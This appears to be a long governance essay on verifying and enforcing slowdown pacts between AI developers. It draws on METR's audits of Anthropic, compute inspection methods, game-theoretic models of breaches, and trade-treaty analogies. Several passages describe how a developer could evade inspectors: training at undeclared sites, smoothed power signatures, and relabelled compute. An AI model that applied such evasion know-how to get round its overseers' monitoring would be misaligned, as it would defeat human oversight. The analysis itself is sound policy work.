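Access and the right to publish are separate, and METR's terms have varied a lot. Besides the pilot, METR published a pre-release check of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

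| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models, including their written reasoning, and other non-public evidence | Approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, published September 1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days' use of the model | Review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off |
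| Misalignment review, published October 20 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report and nothing else | Redact any part or veto publication (Anthropic did neither) |
| Assessment of AI research, published November 5 | About 11 weeks of internal data, plus staff interviews | Redact non-public information, but not hide that it had done so |

The right to disclose redactions is an improvement, because if a company can secretly block a report, its rivals can't infer anything from the absence of bad news.

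### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the best evidence so far of what an outsider can learn inside a frontier developer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared: figures on each stage of training, the computing power used for training in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work. METR relied on records and interviews. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

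Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. A rival watching from outside could not have separated these causes.

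The assessment also showed that a company's public account can differ from its private one. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, according to Brinsa. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, but it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

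This matters for reciprocity because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the events that would trigger Anthropic's conditional promises to delay. A rival that had read only the public report would have thought those promises were further from taking effect than they were.

Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

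The remaining public evidence is fairly weak. On a composite index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A sceptical rival could conclude from the same published numbers that progress had barely sped up. It has to decide how far to trust METR instead of relying on those numbers.

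METR's record gives some reason to trust its independence as an auditor. In May, METR (2026) publicly rejected the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds, but found that the staff survey behind it was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

However, METR depends on being invited back. A reader commenting on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that companies could leave the pilot silently at any time, and that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. The reader concluded that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR wanted clearer standards for what companies disclose in later assessments, and the November terms partly provided them.

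### The auditors due in December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could spread outside checks beyond Anthropic. Six American companies signed it on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. In early December, the signatories met with the administration's AI task force and set dates for them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

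A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company has its own internal standards, so two companies may both pass their audits by meeting different standards. None of the dates concerns how fast a company develops AI. The accord will usefully put more outsiders inside AI companies, but they will have no mutual slowdown to verify unless the companies agree on one.

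### Measuring the computers

Evaluators and auditors mostly read what a company chooses to record. Physical measurements of a data centre can show whether the records are complete.

An inspector would start by counting chips and checking their serial numbers against the manufacturers' sales records. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which could run for a total of 16.8 million chip-hours in a week. If the company declares 15 million chip-hours, the remaining 1.8 million are equivalent to about 10,700 chips running all week. That capacity may have been idle, under repair, or used to train a secret model.

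Power meters help tell these apart. A modern AI chip draws around a kilowatt when busy and much less when idle, so 10,700 busy chips would add roughly 10 megawatts to a data centre's power demand. The meter doesn't show what the chips were doing, though training can leave a signature. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate and then pause in step, and Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that this could make a data centre's demand jump by tens of megawatts. But operators have started to smooth these jumps to protect the power grid, so even an honest company can erase the signature unintentionally.

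Network traffic can help inspectors tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers. Training a model across thousands of chips requires them to exchange results constantly, while a much smaller group of chips can answer a customer's question alone. An inspector could tap the cables between groups of chips, or the parties could agree to limit how much data those cables carry. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers because much of it consists of generating practice answers, which looks very similar.

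The most informative check is to repeat some of the computation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a version of this. During training, chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. The developer would keep a full record of the run. An inspector would later choose some chips, read their fingerprints, and have the developer show where each fingerprint belongs in the record. The inspector could then re-run short stretches of the recorded training to see whether they produce the declared result.

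Inspectors can keep the computation manageable by re-running only a random sample of the record. If 100 of its 10,000 stretches are false, re-running 300 gives a 95% chance of hitting at least one false stretch, with 3% of the computation of the original run. If only ten are false, the inspector must re-run about 2,600 to have the same chance.

Even an honest re-run does not match the original exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) handles this for finished models by repeating a model's answer with the same random choices and measuring how far the two versions diverge. The method could detect, within about 300 words or word fragments, that a provider had secretly substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. It works in software today, but only for answers from a model that the inspector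 can also run. Verifying a frontier training run is a much larger job. Re-running also confirms only declared work, so a company could pass every test while training at a site unknown to the inspectors.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 review by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. According to the review, governments could eventually combine these to verify rules on large-scale AI, but many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested against a determined cheat. By August 2026 a small group of engineers was working on technology to make a slowdown verifiable (Perrigo, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, TIME, 2026). A pact that had to start next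 month would depend mainly on people reading logs.

### Why better inspection can make a deal less attractive

Most of these methods would work better if inspectors could see everything. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why parties refuse this. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but what it reveals may also help an enemy to attack. If no level of inspection can show compliance without giving an enemy that help, the states will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

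After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to search sensitive sites in Iraq to establish that it had no banned weapons. The United States could learn from the same visits how Saddam Hussein's security services worked and where to find them. When American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included those services. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspections even if it was hiding no weapons, although its obstruction had looked like proof that it was hiding them.

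The two-developer game shows how leaks weaken a deal. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and no false alarms, inspection needed to catch cheating only 11% of the time. If inspection also leaks secrets, and this lowers each developer's payoff by a net *s* per round, the deal is worth 2 − *s* more per round than racing, instead of 2, so each side has less to lose by cheating. The required detection rate rises to 0.11 × 2/(2 − *s*), which is 22% when *s* is 1 and 44% when *s* is 1.5. When *s* is above about 1.8, even perfect detection is not enough. More intrusive inspection therefore helps only while it raises the actual detection rate faster than the required rate.

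The secrets that are dangerous for companies to reveal are mostly methods. A rival that learns how to train an equally good model with a third less computing power can use the idea within weeks, and the company that developed it can't take it back. The leader has more such secrets to lose than the companies behind it, so it will probably want the lightest inspection. Anthropic's redactions fit this pattern closely. The evidence that would best convince OpenAI that Anthropic's research had sped up, or later slowed down, may also be what would most help OpenAI go faster.

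Governments have more to fear from inspections than companies do. An inspector's map of a data centre's power supply and cooling would also show a saboteur what to attack. Military work may run on the same chips as civilian work, and a foreign inspector may be a spy. Two companies in the same country can share an evaluator they both trust, but the United States and China would find it harder to agree on one.

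### Kept or broken

A trusted evaluator can ease the trade-off by inspecting everything while disclosing almost nothing to the other side. Suppose developers A and B have both promised to wait 60 days before using a new model in research. The same evaluator reads both companies' logs and announces only whether each company kept its promise. B can then decide whether to continue its own wait without learning how A trains its models. A quarterly verdict on one promise reveals at most one bit of information, so five years of verdicts would reveal at most 20 bits.

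In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the same idea for nuclear inspections. They wanted to confirm that a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon. Engineers built prototype instruments that took the measurements behind an "information barrier" and displayed only a green or red light. The host had to trust that the instruments leaked nothing, and the inspector had to trust that they were not rigged to show green. The governments never put the system into regular use.

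A one-word verdict of "kept" or "broken" is useful only if an evaluator can check the promise. Evaluators can mostly use logs to check whether anyone used a model for capabilities research before March 1. It is harder to tell whether the pace of research has doubled. Even with extensive access, METR publicly estimated the speedup at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so an evaluator who had to give a one-word verdict on a limit of two would have been close to guessing.

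The evaluator also needs to be able to report that it could not determine whether a company complied. Anthropic was free to refuse METR's individual requests. If a company can do that under a pact and the evaluator may report only "kept" or "broken", the company can refuse the request that would expose a breach and then claim the benefit of the doubt. The parties could agree that a refusal counts as a breach, much as the naval powers treated Japan's silence in 1938. An accused company should be able to see the evidence against it, which carries little risk because any secrets in that evidence are the company's own.

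Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on verdicts at all. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' safety claims are far too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should produce new evidence about the danger and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn safety methods from one another, which they now do mainly through public documents. Outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and everyone could judge whether an evaluator had been competent or just friendly to the company.

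This objection is persuasive for assessments of risk, because the science is so unsettled that nobody should have to accept a verdict of "safe" on one organisation's word. It is a weaker objection to a verdict on whether a company waited 60 days, where there is little science to dispute and the supporting records could help a rival. Cotra's last point still applies, however, because a bare verdict of "kept" does not let outsiders catch a lazy evaluator. A second evaluator who repeats some of the checks in confidence would help.

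An evaluator that knows several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they refer to the model by a codename. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group got anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

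## Whether concessions can be made equal and withdrawn in time

An evaluator's report that developers A and B both kept their promises does not show that the promises were worth the same. Governments that traded tariff cuts could compare what each had given, because customs officers recorded the value of every shipment. They could also respond slowly without losing much, because a broken tariff promise did its damage gradually, and most of the damage stopped when the offender lowered the duty again. But a developer that secretly continues training gains capability that it still has after its rival finds out.

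### How trade officials price a broken promise

Article XXVIII of the GATT lets a government raise a duty it has promised to keep low, after negotiating with the countries that export the product. The government usually offers them lower duties on other goods. If they refuse, it may raise the duty anyway. They then have six months to withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions", on 30 days' notice, according to the text quoted in *United States v. Star Industries, Inc*.

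That case came out of the "chicken war" of the early 1960s. The European Economic Community had raised its charges on imported poultry, and American sales to West Germany collapsed. The United States put its loss at $46 million a year, while the Community put it at $19 million. They asked a GATT panel to decide, and it settled on $26 million. The United States then raised its duties on trucks, brandy, potato starch and dextrin to recover about that much, and a brandy importer went to court. The panel could choose a figure between the two estimates because both measured the same trade in dollars.

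Later rules leave less to argue about. Under the *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXVIII*, a government that replaces a low duty on unlimited imports with a low duty on a fixed quota must estimate future trade in two ways and use the higher figure. The first method takes average annual trade over three recent years and adds the average growth rate or 10%, whichever is greater. The second adds 10% to the latest year's trade. If a country has exported $100 million a year for three years, both methods give $110 million. A quota of $80 million therefore obliges the importing government to compensate for $30 million of trade, although it cuts off only $20 million of current trade. Nobody knows whether exports would have grown by 10%, but the formula settles disputes because governments accepted it before any arose.

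Governments often agree on compensation before anyone withdraws a concession. When Canada put an emergency levy on strawberries, the United States accepted some concessions on other goods and a timetable for removing the levy, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *The GATT Provisions on Compensation and Retaliation* (1973).

### What a six-week delay is worth

AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, as the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* points out, and the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what it can do. The length of a delay is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect substitute because equally long delays can have very different effects.

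Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects of Anthropic's recent steps and proposals on December 1, 2026. They used two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher would match the best human researchers and fully automate AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, could automate nearly all white-collar work.

A 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research would delay the first milestone by a median of about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland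 thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

By these estimates, the 14-day wait, though shorter, delays the first milestone about five to seven times as much as the six-week delay postpones danger. This is because the wait applies to each new model, while the six-week delay applies to only one training run. Researchers can also keep running experiments and improving their methods during those six weeks, so the delayed run can start with better methods.

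Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

Anthropic's other steps are even harder to compare. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability research to safety and security. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. To match these steps, OpenAI would need to know how many staff transfers are equivalent to a week of delay, and no one has a formula for that.

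Lifland warns that the estimates are medians of wide distributions. They can also depend heavily on one assumption. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI learns only slowly to judge which research results will be valuable in real use, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If AI learns this as fast as other research skills, TED-AI arrives 20 months earlier, in June 2027.

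Waiting periods matter most when AI research is accelerating quickly, so their value depends on a speed that forecasters dispute, though a 20-month error in the date does not mean a 20-month error in that value. If A expects fast progress and B expects slow progress, they can disagree in good faith about whether a 60-day wait is a fair exchange for a limit on computing power.

### Days, chips or safety arguments

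Developers can avoid some of these disputes by each making the same concession. The main proposals would limit how soon a company may use a new model, how much computing power it may devote to research, or how much risk it may impose.

A waiting period needs a precise starting point because a model changes continually during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a short code identifying one exact version of the model. The waiting period would start that day, and until it ended the developer could use that version only for safety testing.

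The rule would also have to cover models bought from other companies. A follower's newest model may be weaker than one the leader already sells. If the follower could use the leader's model for research, it would lose almost nothing by setting its own aside. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rule that would prevent this by limiting AI research to models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

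A limit on computing power is the closest thing to a limit on tonnage, since inspectors can count chips and hours. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a company that had been using 64% of its computing power for capability research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

Cutting the computing power used for research slows progress less than proportionally. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quadrupling that computing power only doubles the speed of research, and the total stock of chips keeps growing. Cutting research's share of the total from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the takeoff (the period from automated coding to TED-AI) from 18 months to only 22.1. By the same formula, a cut to 5% lengthens it to about 33 months.

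*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that halving the growth of computing power would also halve the growth rate of AI time horizons, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. The projection rests on the disputable assumption that better software cannot set off runaway progress by itself. A pact to "cut computing by half" would therefore have to state whether it meant halving the amount of computing power, which could cause a modest delay, or halving its growth, which could cause a lasting slowdown.

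Companies could also evade a cap. A developer could pay another firm to generate training data, or train on records of its customers' conversations and count the computing as customer service. Better algorithms would weaken the cap too, because developers could do more with the same chips each year.

Some developers might offer to spend more on safety instead of slowing down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs racing at full speed have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making each lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety lowers this to 53.6%, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. That limit is drastic and stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. Even so, a developer that gives up speed should not accept a rival's safety spending as an equal concession.

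Limits on risk are the most attractive in principle. A company would have to make a safety case, a documented argument that its models are safe enough, and assessors might require it to keep the chance of existential catastrophe below 1% per month. The company could then go faster when progress was safe, and would gain from choosing a slower but safer design.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement and might favour some companies over others. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a company that only promised to stop later.

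A share of computing power is probably the best unit for a pact that has to start soon. The effect of limiting that share is uncertain, but an auditor can measure the share the same way at every company. Other limits depend on the same records of computing use. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any limit, including a waiting period, on computers that nobody was monitoring.

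The parties might still want to add an age limit on models. According to the AI Futures Project, a constant cap on computing gains most of its extra time while capabilities are fairly low and there is less danger. Compared with a cap, an age limit allows faster progress early and slows it more later.

### The same limit for a leader and a follower

Suppose A has 900,000 chips and B has 100,000. If each may use at most 15% of its chips for capability research, A can use 135,000 and B can use 15,000. A keeps its ninefold advantage, which B could call unfair. If each may instead use at most 15,000 chips, A gives up 98% of its possible research computing while B gives up 85%, which A could call unfair.

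The United States has about the same advantage over China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at roughly nine to one and considers it more important than a research lead of a few months. If so, the United States could safely give up some time, but it would lose a great deal under an equal limit on chips.

Equal delays preserve the leader's lead, so the follower gives up its chance to close the gap. The follower also loses a source of progress when the leader stops, because it learns from the leader's published methods and copies its models. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A leader that pauses alone for three months therefore loses less than three months of its lead.

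The follower may not want an equal pause. In the pacing equilibrium described by Fudenberg and Koh, a company that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits for it if safety research is not too far behind the leader's technology. Both then advance at the speed of safety research. If safety research is far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing to protect its lead, despite the danger. In the laboratory, players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also turned to unsafe development when they fell behind.

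The parties could agree on unequal terms, such as a 90-day wait for the leader and 60 days for everyone else. But this would reopen the argument about what each concession is worth, and in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiments, most negotiations over tailored packages failed. A common limit with an exemption for small developers would be easier to negotiate.

### How long a breach can run

Trade partners also have time to respond, because the GATT gives them six months to withdraw their concessions. During that time the offender gains some extra protection for its industries but no lasting power over its partners.

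In the two-developer example, suppose A can race for *k* rounds before B responds. A gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards, while holding back would give it 3 every time. With a discount factor of δ, A keeps the deal if

5(1 − δ^*k*) + δ^*k* ≤ 3.

This simplifies to δ^*k* ≥ 0.5, which is the earlier condition when *k* is 1. If δ is 0.9, the deal holds with a response time of six rounds, because 0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53, but fails with seven, because 0.9 to the seventh is about 0.48. If each round lasts three months, B would have a year and a half to respond.

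This generous limit depends on the payoff of 5. If racing alone instead has a payoff of 20, because even a short lead lets a company dominate the market or gives a country a decisive military advantage, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 17/19. Even if B responds in the next round, δ must be at least 0.895. At δ = 0.9 the deal just holds, and it fails if B takes one more round to respond.

The game may also end before B can respond, for example because a new government cancels the deal or a third company overtakes both. If the chance of this after each round is *q*, the discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − *q*). For δ = 0.9, the table shows how many rounds a breach can last before the deal stops deterring it.

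| Chance that the game ends after each round | Racing alone pays 5 | Racing alone pays 9 | Racing alone pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 5% | 4 | 1 | No deal possible |
| 10% | 3 | 1 | No deal possible |
| 20% | 2 | No deal possible | No deal possible |

In the last column, even a 0.6% chance per round is too high. A developer that believes a decisive lead is possible will therefore break almost any deal that relies only on the threat of withdrawal.

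How decisive a lead would be is partly a matter of opinion, but race models suggest that the prize for coming first causes most of the extra risk from racing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs go too fast both because they compete for a commercial prize and because each ignores some of the danger it creates for the others. Removing the competition for the prize before addressing the ignored danger closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if that chance is 25%.

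### A response time that shrinks

A pause also becomes easier to break as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that both stop capability research while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The follower catches up faster because it has more chips, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

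An inspection system that was fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breach, the leader has two months to spare at the start of the pause. A year into the pause, the same delay would mean that they report a breach more than a month after the follower has caught up.

Gan then asks how much inspection the two countries would pay for. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breach 3.2 and an open race 1. A country that is caught in time has to race, so it gains by cheating unless the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. As the time available to catch a breach shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep the same chance. The necessary inspections cost each country 0.86 at the start and 1.80 after two years. Avoiding a race is worth 1.5, so the countries stop being willing to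 pay for inspections after 18.9 months.

| Change to the example | When the deal stops being worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never starts |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

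The last row probably fits the leading American companies best, since they are usually only a few months apart. A follower with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. Halving the cost of inspections would make a deal possible.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not a forecast of how long a real pact would last. The decline in response time is more robust, because it follows from growing computing power and would occur under any payoffs. Growing computing power also makes withdrawal more dangerous than in trade. A government that restores an old tariff returns roughly to where it was, but a developer that resumes after two years has many more chips than when it stopped and may advance much faster than before. The AI Futures Project worries that unused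 computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international deal collapsed. Its plan for such a deal includes mutual threats to destroy computing power.

When a race is very dangerous, the leader's threat to resume it may be empty at first. If Gan uses the model's own estimates of catastrophe, 80% in a race and 2.3% after a three-year joint pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach by racing. After about six months of safety research, racing is survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but the deal lasts only until month 10.4. Both sides may therefore need a response to breaches other than returning to full-speed development.

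Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result about hidden progress. In one version of their model, each company sees its rival's new technology only when the rival deploys it. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, and a company that has promised to keep pace with safety research secretly goes at full speed for six months. It gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress, and keeps that lead if both companies then race. When the danger is low, pacing fails even if the delay before discovery is very short. At moderate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is high enough, no company gains by racing ahead of safety research, so pacing survives however long discovery takes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress before deployment.

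### When better information raises the risk

Information can also make a race more dangerous, as *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows with a model. In the model, several teams each have some level of skill and choose how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster is.

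In a version with two teams, disaster is more likely when skill levels are public. Each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its level of safety, also between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI does no harm if it wins, and each team values only a safe win of its own. If neither team knows any skill level, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both skill levels are public, the weaker team will give up as much safety as it must to win, so the stronger team can win only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in skill. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

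The information can still help when the lead is greater than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, because the stronger team can then choose more safety than it would have without it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds both effects, with rivals competing harder when they learn they are close and less when they learn they are far apart. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

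In the two-team game, each side chooses once and cannot respond to the other. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, so earlier information about hidden progress helps them sustain restraint. This suggests that close rivals should be careful about publishing exact comparisons of their strength before they have a deal. Once they have a deal, they need prompt news of breaches more than a ranking, and an evaluator can tell them whether the deal has been kept or broken without revealing who is ahead.

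### What small steps can fix

Developers could begin with a concession too small to be worth cheating on. In the proposal by annawang, the waiting period starts at 10 days and might rise to 90.

Smaller steps do not automatically make cheating less attractive. In the earlier case, where racing alone yields 20, suppose A and B make half the concession and this halves all their gains. Each then gets 2 from mutual restraint, and a lone racer gets 10.5. The discount factor must still be at least 0.895, because the reward for cooperation and the temptation to cheat have shrunk in the same proportion. But if half the concession gives a cheater a lead too short to be decisive, the lone racer might get only 3. The required discount factor then falls to 0.5, and at 0.9 the deal can survive a breach of six rounds.

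Conceding in small steps is most useful when one large lead is worth far more than two leads of half the size. It also lets the parties test their inspectors and measure how much a concession slows research, which would remove some of the guesswork in judging whether concessions are equal. The AI Futures Project expects that trusted risk assessments could allow companies to reduce risk step by step, but it calls this arrangement very fragile because any frontier company could set everyone racing again.

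Increasing concessions gradually cannot remove the temptation to cheat. Once A and B have reached a 90-day wait or a full pause, a secret breach is as valuable as if they had started there. The parties should therefore enlarge the concession only as fast as they shorten the time it takes to discover and respond to a breach.

Other terms could give them more time. Limiting the growth of computing power would slow the decline that Gan describes. Sharing safety work would make the deal more valuable. In Gan's example, if inspectors also verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the deal remains worthwhile until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Keeping staff and chips ready to restart would let an honest developer respond sooner, but a cheater could use the same readiness to get further ahead before anyone noticed.

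## Rivals outside the deal

Fast inspections and small first steps can keep two developers to their agreement, but they do nothing about a third that never signed. If A and B hold back while C keeps racing, C faces slower competitors without having given anything up, and A and B get less safety from their restraint than they expected. If C is strong enough, A will want to start racing again to keep up with it, and then B will too.

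### Free riders on tariff cuts

Trade negotiators met this problem early, partly because of the most-favoured-nation rule, which requires a government to extend to all covered partners the best terms it gives any one of them. The rule reassures a country that makes concessions in return for a lower tariff, because the other government cannot later give a competitor a better deal. But it also gives every other covered country the lower tariff without requiring a concession in return. If each of them expects this, each will wait for another country to make the concessions.

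Under the 1934 act, American negotiators limited the benefit to outsiders by bargaining over each good with its principal supplier, the country that sold the United States the most of it. If that country supplies 80% of the imports, outsiders get only a fifth of the benefit. Defining the good narrowly can reduce their share further. In the early 1900s Germany set a special rate for cattle raised at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed each year above 800 metres, which helped Swiss exporters but did little for Danish ones. Roosevelt could also withhold the new, lower duties from countries that discriminated against American goods, as he did with Germany from 1935.

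In *Do Countries Free Ride on MFN?*, Ludema and Mayda (2009) studied how much free riding remained. In their model, only the largest exporters of a good take part in negotiations over it, while the smaller ones free ride. They measured the concentration of exporters by adding up the squares of their market shares, so one exporter with the whole market scores 1 and ten equal exporters score 0.1. American tariffs were lower on goods with higher scores, as the model predicted. In a 2013 study of more than 30 members of the World Trade Organization, they found the same pattern where the importer had market power. They also estimated that negotiations had lowered these countries' average tariff by 22% to 27%, by making them take account of the harm their tariffs did to foreign exporters.

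Bargaining with principal suppliers therefore still left a good deal of free riding, and its main effect was that some tariffs were never cut. When ten countries each sold a tenth of some good, none had much reason to offer concessions in return for a lower tariff, so the tariff stayed high.

### When the outsider can take the lead

By this measure, a bargain over AI looks easy. If the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, as Parrack estimates, the two countries score 0.82. A tariff negotiator would gladly sign a deal with a country that supplied 90% of a product and leave out the other suppliers.

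An outsider to a tariff deal gains roughly in proportion to its share of the trade. A country that sells a tenth of America's imported sugar gets about a tenth of the benefit of a lower duty, and it remains a small supplier. An AI developer with a tenth of the computing power, however, could overtake the others during a long pause. If it then built a model that nobody could control, the members of the deal would suffer the disaster that they had paused to prevent.

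Consider five developers of equal strength. Each one that holds back gives up 3 and makes all five, itself included, safer by an amount worth 1 to each. If everyone holds back, each gets 5 − 3 = 2, and if nobody does, each gets 0. If four hold back, they get 1 each and the outsider gets 4. The four resent the outsider, but they are still better off than with no deal. Tariff negotiators are usually in this position.

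Now suppose an outsider that races also takes customers and staff from the members, lowering each member's payoff by 2. The four members then get −1 each and would do better to drop the deal, which is worth having only if all five join.

### Waiting for enough signatures

Under a minimum participation rule, a deal takes effect only when enough parties have joined. If the five developers require all five signatures, a developer that stays out gets 0 instead of 4, because the deal never takes effect. It does better by signing, which gets it 2.

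Governments usually base the threshold for a treaty to take effect on both the number of countries that ratify and their size. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's supply of the controlled chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55, including industrialised countries that produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States, with about 36%, refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. A high threshold gives the last few parties bargaining power. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, several of which have refused.

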